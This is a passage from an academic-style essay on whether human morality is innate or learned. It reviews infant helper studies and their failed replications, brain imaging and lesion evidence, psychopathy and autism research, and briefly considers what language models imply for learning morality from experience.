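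Dahl and Killen's best evidence is that children's views change gradually, in directions that make sense. Infants start to help others around their first birthday, for instance by handing back a pen that an adult has dropped, but they often prefer to carry on playing. During the second year they become more helpful on average and also hit and kick more, sometimes for no apparent reason. Dahl and Killen infer that infants enjoy joining in and don't yet think of helping as good or required. Three- and four-year-olds already judge acts wrong out of concern for others' welfare. But they still divide things equally between a rich character and a poor one, even though they accept that another child might fairly give the poor one more. At five or six they give more to the poor one themselves.

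A ready-made moral code would not obviously develop like this, but morality learned through apprenticeship might. Constructivists say much less than Nichols about the steps that take a child from one view to the next.

Constructivists disagree with niche theorists about what other people contribute. Sterelny and Heyes think competent adults organise or supply much of what a child learns, whereas constructivists think other people mainly provide the events from which the child draws conclusions. By Heyes's test, much of this is learning *about* others, since Mia could learn what snatching does to Sam from children who had no morals at all. Constructivists can therefore easily explain why the young sometimes reject what their elders teach. Dahl and Killen object that socialisation theories, which treat moral development as complying with the community's norms, make morality relative to whatever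 a community approves.

Children's resistance to authority seems like the best test of whether their experience is rich enough to learn morality from. Across a range of cultures, three- and four-year-olds question rules they consider unduly harmful or unfair, and give the harm or unfairness as their reason. A niche theorist can reply that someone taught them to. A girl who tells her teacher that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it may be repeating what her mother told her, and communities can value objections as much as obedience. The most useful children to study would be those whose families and teachers all demand obedience and discourage argument. If they object to harmful orders at the same age as other children, they probably worked out for themselves that such orders are wrong.

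### The infant as an autonomous learner

The philosopher Peter Railton reports that finding about resistance and takes it as a sign that ethical learning partly precedes instruction. His *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) describes infants as largely autonomous ethical learners, who form moral evaluations from experience much as they learn about objects and causes. He rejects the premises that experience is poor and that general-purpose learning is weak.

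Railton begins with language. Even a baby born with a complete grammar would have to pick out speech from other noises, find its recurring units and work out what people were referring to. Infants seem to do this by forming expectations and learning from surprises. Within weeks of birth they begin to expect certain sequences of sounds. By nine months they can tell what someone is trying to do, and by twelve to sixteen months they can relate means to goals. Since infants can learn this much by making predictions and correcting them, Railton sees no need to suppose a special module for language, and he thinks morality may be similar.

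Railton connects prediction to morality through an idea from control theory, the "Good Regulator Theorem", which says roughly that regulating a system as well as possible requires a model of that system. A baby depends on other people for nearly everything, so she has to model them to get what she needs. At first she may assume that they want and know what she does, but this leads to bad predictions, and she gradually learns that other people have desires, beliefs and hidden feelings of their own. Railton compares this to the way foraging animals build maps that are not centred on themselves, which let them plan routes between distant places. A child with such a map of her social world can see how things stand for another child as well as for herself. She can also tell, from how one child treats another, whether to trust that child with her own toys.

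Moral judgement requires the ability to represent other people's concerns, foresee the effects of actions, recognise intentions and assess who is trustworthy. Children who are better at understanding other minds tend to get on better with their peers, at the time and later, even when researchers control for other abilities.

But someone can understand people without caring about them, as a successful con artist understands his victim. Railton answers that infants are cooperative from the start, and have to be. A baby who refused to trust her eyes until she had proof that they were reliable would never learn anything, because she would need her eyes to get the proof. If she refused to trust people, she would miss nearly everything they could show her. So infants trust first and become more selective later. In their second year, they also help strangers without encouragement or reward. As for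 the con artist, Railton distinguishes exploiting a community that shares knowledge from building one. He adds that psychopaths are poor at controlling impulses and foreseeing bad outcomes even for themselves, so they are not the coolly rational people they are often thought to be.

This makes Railton's infant less of a blank slate than "general-purpose learning" suggests. She starts out curious, trusting and inclined to cooperate. Railton can say that these dispositions serve all learning, not just moral learning. That seems right for curiosity and trust, but less clearly so for the urge to help a stranger finish a task. A moral foundations theorist might reasonably call that urge an innate moral sensitivity, and the two accounts would then differ in little more than terminology.

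Railton is closer to the niche account than Dahl and Killen are, because he thinks that much of what we call an individual's intelligence is social in origin. He also accepts that children grow more partial to familiar people and later to their own group, and that shared activities can reduce such bias. But in Sterelny's account adults arrange the child's lessons, while in Railton's they are mainly what the child is trying to understand. If Railton is right, a child with ordinary company and little moral instruction should learn most of what she needs to know about harm, intention and trust, whereas Sterelny would expect her to fall behind.

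### What language models add

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are general-purpose learners that have mastered language. For decades nobody could point to such a learner, so it was easy to doubt that one was possible. Developers give the models no grammar. The models learn by predicting text and being adjusted after each error, using more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that many theorists in the 1960s thought only innate, rule-governed structures could explain people's open-ended use of language. Models that start from scratch now reply fluently to almost any request, which systems with hand-written rules never did as well.

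If a language model can learn grammar from text without inheriting any, perhaps a general-purpose learner could learn complex moral distinctions from what people say and do. The claim that it could not, even with unlimited evidence, looks much less secure now than it did in 1999, when Dwyer first based an argument on what parents say to their children.

It doesn't follow that children learn morality this way. Dwyer's argument was about the evidence that children have, and a model has vastly more. A method that needs a huge amount of text to learn a distinction may learn nothing from the conversation a young child hears. Chai and Railton themselves caution that these models learn language in a fundamentally different way from people.

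The kind of data may matter even more than the amount. Competent adults wrote most of a language model's training text, which includes verdicts, excuses, laws, sermons, advice and philosophy. Most children have never heard of the principle of double effect, but text from a large part of the internet probably mentions it many times, along with Switch, Footbridge and Loop and several explanations of how they differ. If a model trained on that text judges Ned more harshly than Oscar, it may be drawing on explicit instruction that children don't get. Developers also usually train chatbots further on how to respond, so their moral answers don't show what they would have learned from text alone.

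In other ways the child has better evidence than a language model, which has no direct experience of such conflicts. When a truck is snatched from Sam, Mia sees Sam's face, remembers how it felt when the same thing happened to her, and finds out what happens when she shouts. Chai and Railton stress that acting in the world is a way to test one's picture of it, since the results can show that the picture was wrong. A few such tests might teach Mia what a text-trained model could learn only from thousands of descriptions, so the model's need for huge amounts of text doesn't show that a child's experience is too limited to learn morality from.

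A fairer comparison would use a model trained only on recordings of what one child saw and heard in her first few years. If the model learned to distinguish putting from leaving, or Ned's case from Oscar's, nativists would have to give up the claim that such experience lacks the necessary information. If it failed, nativists could still be wrong, because a child might also learn from acting and from being treated in certain ways, which the model could not do from recordings.

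## What infants show before they are taught

Mia has had three years of scoldings, stories and snatched toys, so nobody can know what she would have understood without them. Testing younger children helps because they have had less of this experience. A six-month-old can't follow an explanation of why snatching is wrong, and few parents would give her one. If she still prefers a kind stranger to a nasty one, moral nativists can propose that the preference is inherited. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) suggest that if natural selection favoured forming impressions of others, the ability might emerge in infancy, before much chance for social learning, and experience would then strengthen or redirect it.

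The niche theorists Heyes and Sterelny both think children are born with some social traits, but they disagree about how many. If these traits turned out to include a dislike of wrongdoers, adults would contribute less to children's moral development than either theorist supposes.

An ability that appears early may still be learned. By six months, other people have fed, carried and comforted a baby thousands of times, and Dahl and Killen count this as morally relevant experience. Infants also learn fast. Heyes cites research in which eight-month-olds picked out recurring "words" from a stream of meaningless syllables after a few minutes of listening.

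The fact that nearly all infants develop an ability does not necessarily mean it is innate. Carpendale, Parnell and Wallbridge (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Knowledge in Structuring Approaches to Moral Development*, compare development to the growth of a forest. Mature forests in the Pacific Northwest tend to consist of red cedar and Douglas fir, although no seed contains a plan of the forest. The same outcome recurs because the same species grow under the same conditions.

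Researchers still infer that a trait is innate because it appears early. *Origin and Development of Moral Sense* (Limone and Toto, 2022) reviewed 26 studies and concluded that the moral sense is innate, largely because young children already show moral discernment and a wish to help.

### The climber on the hill

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published the best-known infant study in this debate. As Heyes describes it, infants between six and ten months old watched a red circle with googly eyes climb halfway up a slope and go back down, twice. On the third attempt, the circle sometimes met a yellow triangle and went up to the top with it, and sometimes met a blue square and went down to the bottom with it. An experimenter then offered the infant the triangle and the square.

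All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the triangle, which was the helper. The ten-month-olds also looked longer when the climber later approached the hinderer than when it approached the helper, as though this surprised them. In another version, the shapes pushed an object that had no eyes and never moved by itself. Infants showed no preference in that version, which suggests that they weren't simply drawn to whatever pushes things upwards.

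Hamlin and colleagues concluded that infants can see a moving shape as trying to do something, and like or dislike others according to how those others treat it. Bloom later wrote that "some sense of good and evil seems to be bred in the bone," a line Carpendale and colleagues quote.

In 2012, five years after the study, Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out a flaw in its design. The climber bounced when it reached the top, which babies enjoy watching, while the hinderer's scene included a collision, which they may not enjoy. A baby could learn to like the helper because it appeared with the bounce. When Scarf and colleagues made the climber bounce at the bottom of the hill instead, infants tended to choose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, they showed no preference.

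Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied that Scarf's climber had loose eyes that didn't stay fixed on the top of the hill, so the babies may not have realised that it was trying to get there. That could explain why they didn't favour the helper, but not why they favoured whichever shape came with the bounce, so the bounce itself must have had some appeal.

A better reply is that other shows have no bounce. In one by Hamlin and Wynn, a puppet drops its ball, and another either gives it back or takes it away. Woo and colleagues report that five-month-olds reached more for the puppet that gave the ball back, and that three-month-olds looked more at it. A bounce can't explain these results, but a puppet that returns a ball is also joining in a game, and babies may like characters who join in with others, whether or not anyone benefits.

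### Other laboratories try it

By 2018, according to Heyes, only 37% of the experiments by other researchers had found a preference for helpers. That is more than chance would produce if infants had no preference and laboratories published all their failures. But a preference as strong as the one reported in 2007 should have appeared in almost every experiment.

Some of the failed replications are hard to blame on careless copying. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to repeat a study in which infants watched a puppet struggle to open a box. In the original study, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped. The first attempt followed the published method as closely as possible and the second changed a few details, but neither reproduced the result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020),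 in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, showed infants an animated version of the hill scene after getting detailed advice from Hamlin herself. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper. If three quarters of infants preferred helpers, a result this low would occur in about one in 500 such experiments.

The largest test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of laboratories that run the same infant experiment. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), by Kelsey Lucca and many colleagues, including Hamlin, reports this test, the consortium's fourth project. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 gave usable results. Among those who watched a climber, 49% reached for the helper. Among those who watched shapes push a lifeless object, 56% reached for the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably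 from 50%.

With roughly 300 infants watching the climber, the project would very probably have detected even a 60% preference. But every laboratory used the same version of the hill, and its events may have moved too fast for babies to follow. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (2026), which looks back on ten years of ManyBabies, warns that current infant methods have limitations that larger samples alone can't fix.

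Hamlin and her co-authors accept the failures but not the conclusion that the preference is an illusion. Woo and colleagues argue that infants have preferred kind characters to unkind ones across many shows, with live actors, puppets and animated shapes, and that analyses pooling the studies still find a robust preference. One of the analyses they cite dates from 2018, so it can't include ManyBabies. Pooling published studies also tends to exaggerate an effect if disappointing results go unpublished. A large study with a plan published in advance avoids this problem.

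Their own new experiments partly support both sides. They tested 141 eleven-month-olds over video calls, using the show with the ball. In the first experiment, one puppet always helped and the other always hindered, and infants looked more at the helper. The next experiment included inconsistent puppets, which behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. In one planned analysis, infants looked more at whichever puppet had been more helpful overall, but the other analyses did not show this, and infants showed no surprise when a puppet changed its behavior. When the one opposite act came first instead of last, infants showed no preference.

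An ability that works only with perfectly consistent people would be of limited use in a nursery, where the same child may share at breakfast and snatch before lunch. The ability may improve with age, since in an earlier study 15- to 18-month-olds reached for the character who had been kinder overall. The modular account can explain any such improvement by maturation, and the niche-based account can explain it by another half-year of dealing with inconsistent people.

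### Liking and judging

Dahl and Killen point out that even if infants prefer helpers, choosing one puppet over another doesn't mean thinking the other one is bad, just as a child who takes the chocolate biscuit isn't condemning the plain one. Infants also prefer puppets for nonmoral reasons, such as liking the same food. In a 2013 study by Hamlin and colleagues, infants even preferred a puppet that harmed another one whose taste in food differed from theirs. This finding makes it harder to call the preference a moral sense, though it wouldn't surprise a moral foundations theorist who thinks people inherit loyalty to their own side.

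Hamlin has since tested for the preference in babies who have had almost no time to learn it. The It's Innate podcast episode *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026) discusses her recent paper in *Nature Communications*, in which five-day-old babies preferred scenes of helping to scenes of hindering. If other laboratories confirm this result, it will be the best evidence nativists have from infants.

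At that age, though, a preference is only a tendency to look. Newborns also look longer at face-like patterns than at scrambled ones, and nobody takes this as evidence that they judge faces favourably. Looking longer at one scene than another is also further from moral judgement than choosing between the characters in it. Oddly, the ManyBabies infants, who were months older, showed no preference for the helper. Watching and reaching may depend on different processes, or one of the results may be wrong.

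Studies of fairness raise similar questions. Woo and colleagues cite several in which infants preferred someone who had divided things equally to someone who hadn't. Other studies measure what infants expect by comparing how long they look at equal and unequal divisions. In a 2017 study of 150 infants, Talee Ziv and Jessica Sommerville found that a greater interest in unequal divisions emerged between six and twelve months. Around those ages, infants who had already begun to share at home were more likely to show this interest, and among older infants, those with siblings showed it more.

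This correlation looks more like evidence of learning than the helper studies do. Fair-minded parents might pass on genes for fairness, but having siblings isn't inherited. Siblings give a baby daily practice in having to share, and some chances to see what happens when somebody gets more. The correlation still doesn't prove that babies learn fairness from siblings, since families with several children differ from others in many ways.

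Babies may also look longer at a three-to-one split only because they notice it is uneven. Carpendale and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that divides resources equally but that no one would say has a principle of fairness. Limone and Toto describe a study in which children up to 30 months old connected "good" with characters who helped, but not with characters who shared things equally. If fairness is innate, children seem slow to connect it with being good.

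### Helping with the laundry

The evidence for early helping is stronger, because researchers keep finding the same behavior. In a 2006 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, an adult dropped an object and tried unsuccessfully to reach it. Eighteen-month-olds often handed it back, and did so more often than when he had thrown it down on purpose. They could apparently tell that he wanted it, and they helped without being offered a reward. In 2011, Warneken, Tomasello and colleagues found that three-year-olds who had worked together for a reward usually split it equally, even when one child could easily have kept most of it.

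Many psychologists take these results to show an inherited inclination to help and share. Heyes complains that they do so without asking where children might have learned it. Children have had plenty of opportunity, since one-year-olds, according to Dahl and Killen, take part in household chores such as putting toys away, cleaning and doing laundry. A toddler who hands a stranger his peg may well have handed her father laundry many times before, and usually been smiled at for it.

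Infants who help once often don't help the next time, although helping would take almost no effort. This also fits Dahl and Killen's view that infants help in order to join in. If infants were mainly concerned about the adult's difficulty, we would expect them to help more reliably.

This explanation leaves open where the wish to take part comes from. Sterelny doesn't think moral rules are innate, but he does think that delight in joint activity is a basic part of human nature, and the chores themselves don't explain why a one-year-old finds laundry so attractive. Most likely, children inherit a desire for company and learn from other people how to be useful. To find out how much they learn, researchers could follow babies from before their first helpful act, record how often adults invite them to join in and thank them for it, and see whether the most encouraged babies become the most helpful.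 If babies whom nobody encouraged helped strangers just as early and as often, that would be strong evidence against Heyes's explanation.

### Crying in company

Newborns often cry when they hear other newborns crying. Many psychologists see this as the beginning of empathy, and much moral feeling seems to depend on catching other people's distress in something like this way. Stephanie Preston and Frans de Waal proposed in 2002 that mammals inherit a "perception-action mechanism" that makes them feel the emotions they observe. Heyes objects that they never said how the mechanism works, and that their proposal fits some of the evidence badly.

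Heyes's main example is a 1971 study by Marvin Simner. If newborns inherited a concern for others, their own recorded crying should upset them less than another baby's, and an older baby's crying should upset them as much as a newborn's. According to Heyes, Simner instead found that newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at another newborn's, and less at a six-month-old's than at a newborn's. She infers that the reaction is learned. Babies are already distressed when they hear themselves cry, so they come to associate that sound with distress, and similar sounds then upset them.

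Heyes's explanation is ingenious, and a few days of crying might well be enough to produce the association. But Grace Martin and Russell Clark reported in 1982 that calm newborns cried when they heard another newborn but hardly reacted to recordings of themselves, which a nativist would expect and Heyes would not. Even Simner's results are compatible with an inherited response to a particular kind of sound, just as ducklings inherit a tendency to follow even though they can follow the wrong mother.

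Heyes also relies on the experiment, published by Basil Englis and colleagues in 1982, in which people came to grimace at smiles. Electrical recordings from their face muscles showed the effect after only 16 trials, and nobody had rewarded the participants for these "envious" or "sadistic" reactions. Heyes accepts that intensive training might override an inherited mechanism, but thinks 16 trials should not.

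The result counts against a fixed empathic reflex, but less against the first-draft kind of innateness that moral foundations theorists have in mind, because they expect experience to revise what is inherited. The participants were adults playing a game, and they might have lost the new reaction within the hour. The experiment shows that experience can quickly change whose feelings we share and whose we enjoy. This is important for anyone running a nursery, regardless of where the original reactions came from.

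### Is the field biased?

Heyes argues more broadly that moral psychologists favour nativism beyond what the evidence supports. The helper study had more than 1,200 citations when she wrote, yet nobody noticed the bounce for five years, and nearly ten passed before it became clear that the result did not replicate reliably elsewhere. She criticises readers for asking too few questions because they liked the answer, but she doesn't accuse Hamlin and her colleagues of bad faith.

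Readers may have liked the finding because babies who disapprove of a blue square make a good story, rather than because they favored the idea of innate morality. The delay in checking it is not enough to show which, since many striking findings in psychology went unchecked for years, including some with no bearing on nativism.

Heyes has better evidence from researchers with no obvious reason to be nativists. Those who study how general-purpose learning could produce moral beliefs mostly cite the infant studies as signs of a large innate contribution, without trying to explain them by the learning processes they know so well. Leading theorists of cultural evolution likewise assume that people have innate "social instincts" but never say what these are in psychological terms. Heyes admits that she could be accused of cherry-picking her own examples. She invites nativists to name their strongest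 studies so that sceptics can propose experiments to decide between the explanations.

If the newborn study holds up, it will support moral foundations theory most, because its proponents would expect a care foundation to produce something like an early attraction to helping. It will support moral grammar less. Nobody has shown that babies distinguish harm used as a means from harm as a side effect, and a liking for helpers would not give them a rule against battery. Sripada and Stich's account requires infants to look for rules, but a baby can prefer a helpful shape without thinking that helping is required. Heyes would have to add something to the starter kit of traits she considers innate. Sterelny could accept the finding easily, since his apprentice model already assumes that children are sociable from the start.

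## Is there a separate mechanism for moral judgement?

Researchers study infants to look for moral abilities that appear before experience could have produced them. The modular account also makes predictions about adults, which researchers can test by scanning adults' brains and asking them to explain their answers.

If Mia, at thirty, has a module for moral judgement, it should do little besides judge moral matters, and her verdicts shouldn't simply follow whatever she has come to believe. It should also be possible for an injury to damage only the module, leaving her clever, attentive and sociable but unable to see what is wrong with theft. Another injury might impair those other abilities and spare her moral judgement.

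The trolley cases offer some evidence of independence. When Railton polled his ethics students over several years, about 80% said they would turn the train in Switch and about 75% said they would not push the man in Footbridge. He points out that this pattern has hardly changed since the 1970s, while opinions about interracial marriage and women's roles have shifted dramatically. Even philosophers who conclude that one should push the man tend to admit that the case still troubles them.

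We would expect this if argument could not affect the mechanism responsible. But old habits also resist argument, and nobody thinks the unease of driving on the unfamiliar side of the road is innate. People also change their moral verdicts when they learn of an excuse or a promise, so if a module produces these judgements, it is quite open to other information.

### Moral judgement in the scanner

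Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which roughly track the activity of nearby neurons. The whole brain is always active, so researchers have to compare two tasks, and the results depend on which two they choose. *Where in the brain is morality?* (Young and Dungan, 2012) describes an early experiment in which people read sentences such as "We break the law when necessary" and, for contrast, "Stones are made of water". In experiments of this kind, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, responded more to the moral sentences. But the sentence about the law also concerns people, and it is more likely to stir emotion than the one about stones.

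Other experimenters tried to match their materials for emotion, or for the number of people in each scene, but still mostly found extra activity in regions that handle emotion and thinking about other minds. Young and Dungan conclude that neuroscientists have found no region or system dedicated to morality. There isn't even a disputed candidate region, as there is for face recognition.

One region that keeps appearing is the right temporoparietal junction, above and behind the right ear, which helps people work out what others believe and intend. Young and colleagues briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses while participants made moral judgements. The participants then gave less weight to intentions and more to outcomes, so they judged failed attempts to harm someone more leniently. This is better evidence than a scan because it shows that the region contributes to the judgement and isn't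 merely active during it.

Meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, have found similar results. Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, combined 50 articles. Of these, 22 (713 participants) used dilemmas and 28 (755 participants) used cases without a dilemma, such as killing someone for money. Both kinds of task engaged the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction on both sides, and the precuneus, which lies towards the back of the brain between the hemispheres. The team then compared this shared pattern of activity with maps from a large database of other imaging studies. The close matches included the maps for "mental states" and "mentalizing" as well as "moral".

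Dilemmas activated the temporoparietal junctions more, while the other cases activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex more. These differences are less certain than the overlap, because Fu and colleagues used a more lenient statistical threshold for them and some of the areas are tiny. Brain activity also depends on the task. *Contextual and Perceptual Brain Processes Underlying Moral Cognition* (Sevinc and Spreng, 2014) pooled 40 studies and found more activity in the temporoparietal junction when people judged moral scenes than when they only looked at them.

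Railton takes such findings to support his view that children learn morality with general-purpose abilities. He notes that moral judgement relies heavily on the default network, connected brain regions that people also use to remember events, imagine possible futures, consider what might have happened, and infer what others are thinking. If children learn morality in much the same way as they learn about causes and people, we should expect moral judgement to use roughly this network.

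This is a fair point, but a moral grammarian would expect much the same network. On Mikhail's account, people must work out who caused what, and with what intention, before they can apply any rule. The scans could be detecting this preparation but not the rules themselves. The default network also does so many things that we can infer little from its activity about which of them a person is doing. Railton himself thinks it is much too early for a definitive picture.

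### Different patterns for different wrongs

Moral foundations theorists propose several separate sensitivities, so they never predicted a single moral centre. Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, tested this view by having 64 people judge short descriptions of wrongdoing during fMRI. Taken together, the moral offences engaged areas known to be involved in understanding other minds more than breaches of convention did. But a machine-learning algorithm could reliably identify from a person's brain activity which foundation they were judging. Frederic Hopp says in UC Santa Barbara's account of the research that this is possible only because the foundations elicit distinct activity.

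However, distinct activity need not come from distinct modules. Stories about purity tend to involve bodies and dirt, and stories about authority tend to involve parents, teachers and bosses. An algorithm might tell them apart by subject matter alone, just as it might tell whether someone is reading about cookery or football. The patterns would support the view that foundations are modules only if they also appeared with new stories on quite different subjects. The activity also varied with participants' politics. This is easy to explain if experience shapes the activity, but the "first draft" version of the theory allows for it too.

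A preprint, *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, makes the bolder claim that a pattern of brain activity can predict how wrong people find an act. Its importance for modularity depends on how specific the pattern is. The pattern would be a serious candidate for a specifically moral process if it did not appear for stories that were equally sad, disgusting or socially awkward but involved no wrongdoing. If it only distinguished wrongdoing from neutral events, it might be a measure of how upset people were.

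### A module without an address

The failure to find a brain region dedicated to morality is weaker evidence against the modular account than it seems. Barrett and Kurzban define a module by its function, and they point out that this definition does not require a module to have its own brain region. A specialised system can share brain tissue with other systems, just as a postal service shares the roads with other traffic. fMRI could also easily miss specialised cells scattered among others, because each point in the image averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons.

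Barrett, Pollet and Stulp (2014) criticise evolutionary psychology in *From computers to cultivation*, but they accept that a functional network can be spread across the brain. They doubt, however, that anyone can identify an evolved mechanism from behaviour without considering how the brain implements it. They cite a computer model of a small circuit of lobster neurons, in which more than 400,000 versions of the circuit produced virtually the same rhythm. If human brains are like this, different people could reliably reach the same verdict about snatching through different circuits, and it would be unclear what natural selection had built apart from a flexible brain.

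Young and Dungan ask what a specifically moral process would do. One proposal is that a "moral faculty" combines judgements about intention, cause and harm into a verdict of "wrong". They reply that people also combine height and radius to judge the volume of a cylinder, and that nobody needs a volume faculty to explain this. A moral faculty would have to do something with its inputs that general reasoning doesn't. They suggest that the concept of harm may be the most promising candidate for a specifically moral one, because it is less obviously useful outside morality than the concepts of cause and intention.

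They also set a demanding standard by requiring a moral brain system to handle only moral judgements and *all* moral judgements, from harm to purity. Moral foundations theorists can reasonably reject the second requirement, because five modules that each handled a different kind of wrong would still be modules.

### When moral judgement breaks down

A module with no fixed location in the brain could still fail by itself, so looking for such a failure is a better test than imaging. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in adulthood comes close to being such a case. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues tested six patients with this damage, and Elisa Ciaramelli and colleagues tested seven. The patients were more willing than other people to approve of pushing a man to his death to save five. According to Young and Dungan, such patients also judged attempted harms, including failed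 murders, more leniently than accidents that caused harm, which is the reverse of the normal pattern.

Such patients keep their general intellectual abilities, so their unusual verdicts don't come from confusion. But they also show blunted emotion and less empathy, which is why Young and Dungan trace the verdicts to emotion and not to a moral faculty. Much of their moral judgement survives. The patients Koenigs tested gave ordinary answers to dilemmas with no up-close harm, such as Switch. Fu and colleagues add that people with this damage may behave irresponsibly while still knowing what the norms are. A person can therefore know that something is wrong without being moved by it, which is a problem for the view that one mechanism supplies both the knowledge and the motivation.

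Prefrontal damage seems to impair moral reasoning more when it occurs in infancy than in adulthood. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal injuries as infants, one when a vehicle ran over her at fifteen months and the other when surgeons removed a tumour at three months. Both grew up in stable homes, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike patients injured as adults, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas at Kohlberg's earliest stages, largely in terms of avoiding punishment.

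The two people also did badly on a gambling task, repeatedly choosing cards that lost them money in the long run, and punishment in general did little to change their behaviour. Their injuries may therefore have impaired their ability to learn from bad outcomes, rather than destroying an innate moral module before it matured. A child who can't learn from bad outcomes will have trouble learning from a teacher's frown, even in a good nursery. This fits the niche account well, since Heyes's starter kit includes caring about social rewards. However, the evidence comes from only two people, and their injuries were not identical.

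Psychopaths are callous and manipulative, but as Railton notes, they also have serious deficits in attention, as well as poor self-control and foresight. Psychopathy is therefore a less purely moral deficit than it first appears. Lenzen, Donges and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the neural correlates of (altered) moral cognition in psychopaths*, pooled imaging experiments on moral tasks and mostly found differences that earlier work had already reported for psychopaths in general. They suggest two further areas, in the midbrain and the inferior parietal cortex, may be more specific to moral cognition, but call these findings preliminary.

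Less extreme groups may not differ on such measures. *Neural Correlates of Moral Evaluation and Psychopathic Traits* compared young men who had multiple problems with a control group, 122 participants in all, as they rated pictures of moral violations and other scenes. The difference in brain activity between the two kinds of picture did not vary significantly between the groups. We can infer little about severe psychopathy from this result, but it counts against assuming that people who behave badly must process moral scenes abnormally.

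### Hitting and pyjamas

Brain activity and bad behaviour are indirect measures of moral judgement. Turiel's task is more direct, and researchers have long used it to test whether someone has the basic capacity for moral judgement. The experimenter describes a moral offence, such as hitting a classmate, and a breach of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. For each, she asks how serious it is, whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it or if it happened in another school or country, and why it is wrong.

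Studies usually find that the acts children think would be wrong even with the teacher's permission are also the ones they judge more serious, wrong everywhere and wrong because they harm a victim. Turiel's followers have found this pattern in many countries and in strict religious communities. Larry Nucci reported that Amish and Mennonite children thought working on a Sunday would be fine if God had made no rule against it, but that hitting would be wrong even without such a rule. If every child sorts offences this way, the pattern might be evidence of a dedicated mechanism for moral judgement.

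James Blair proposed such a mechanism, much simpler than Mikhail's grammar. He suggested that signs of distress normally inhibit aggression, as a submissive posture can stop an attacking dog. Children, on his account, come to see acts as moral offences by associating them with a victim's distress. He thought that psychopaths lack this response and would therefore treat hitting as just another breach of the rules, acceptable if someone in authority permits it.

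In 1995 Blair gave the task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths drew much less of a distinction than the others and were less likely to mention the victim's welfare, as he had predicted. But they tended to treat breaches of convention as wrong even with permission, whereas the theory implied that they would treat moral offences as acceptable. Blair suggested that men hoping for release were trying to show how well they had learned the rules. That is plausible, but if they were answering strategically, we can't tell from their answers whether they could draw the distinction.

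Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl (2012) changed the task by telling 109 offenders how many of the listed acts were moral offences, so that calling everything wrong would no longer help. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts. Some components of psychopathy did, and so did IQ, which would be unexpected if the task measured an isolated moral capacity. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say psychopaths can't tell what is morally wrong.

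Autism provides stronger evidence for a separate mechanism. Blair reported in 1996 that autistic children distinguished moral offences from breaches of convention, even when they failed standard tests of understanding other people's false beliefs. This counts against the view that moral judgement is little more than understanding minds. But moral judgement is not fully independent of that understanding. Young and Dungan cite a study in which autistic adults judged accidental harms more harshly than other adults did, presumably because they gave less weight to innocent intentions. Recognising that hitting hurts may require very little insight into minds, and less than forgiving an accident does.

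The performance of psychopaths and autistic people on the task can reveal a moral mechanism only if the bundled responses occur together. Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues argued in 2007 that they don't. They complained that researchers had relied on playground offences, and asked adults about more varied harms. In one story, a ship's officer whips a drunken sailor. People were much more likely to accept this if it happened three hundred years ago, when whipping was common and legal, than if it happened recently. The wrongness of this serious harm seemed to depend on time and authority.

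Turiel's defenders can reply that these people may have thought the old whipping was a justified punishment, or necessary for safety at sea. If so, they were applying a general principle about *unjustified* harm to different circumstances. This may well explain some of the answers, but it also makes the theory harder to refute, because a defender can say of almost any exception that people saw the harm as justified.

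These features also fail to occur together in some judgements of harmless acts. Nichols found in 2002 that people judged some disgusting acts, such as spitting into one's own water glass at dinner, to be wrong even if the host allowed them. In *Morality*, H. Clark Barrett (2026) observes that communities often treat arbitrary norms as moral, which appears to contradict theories that put conventions outside morality. For instance, some people think they have a moral duty to wear clothes that show their religion, while others regard such displays as socially harmful. Barrett considers the boundary of morality unresolved.

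Young children judge hitting differently from breaking a rule about pyjamas, and critics of the task have not overturned that finding. But children don't need a mechanism that separates moral matters from all others to do this. They need only a sensitivity to obvious harm and some idea of which rules adults can change, and they could learn both.

### A module can be learned

Even if better methods revealed a distinct moral process in adults, one that could fail while the rest of the mind stayed intact, this would not show that nativists are right, because a specialised process can be learned, as reading is. Literate adults have an area towards the back of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words, in much the same place in nearly everyone. A stroke there can leave people able to speak and write but unable to read, sometimes including what they have just written.

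Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues showed in 2010 how much this specialisation depends on experience. They scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal, including some who had never learned to read and others who had learned only as adults. The better a person could read, the more strongly the area responded to written text. Inheritance presumably explains why the area is suited to reading, since it already analyses shapes, but its response to words comes from years of practice.

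Moral judgement could specialise in the same way. By thirty, Mia will have spent far more time judging people's conduct than most people spend learning a trade. The developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith argued in 1992 that development can produce modules as well as start from them. Both leading niche theorists could accept this. Sterelny could say that his apprentices develop modules through practice, and Heyes could say that her "gadgets" are modules of this kind.

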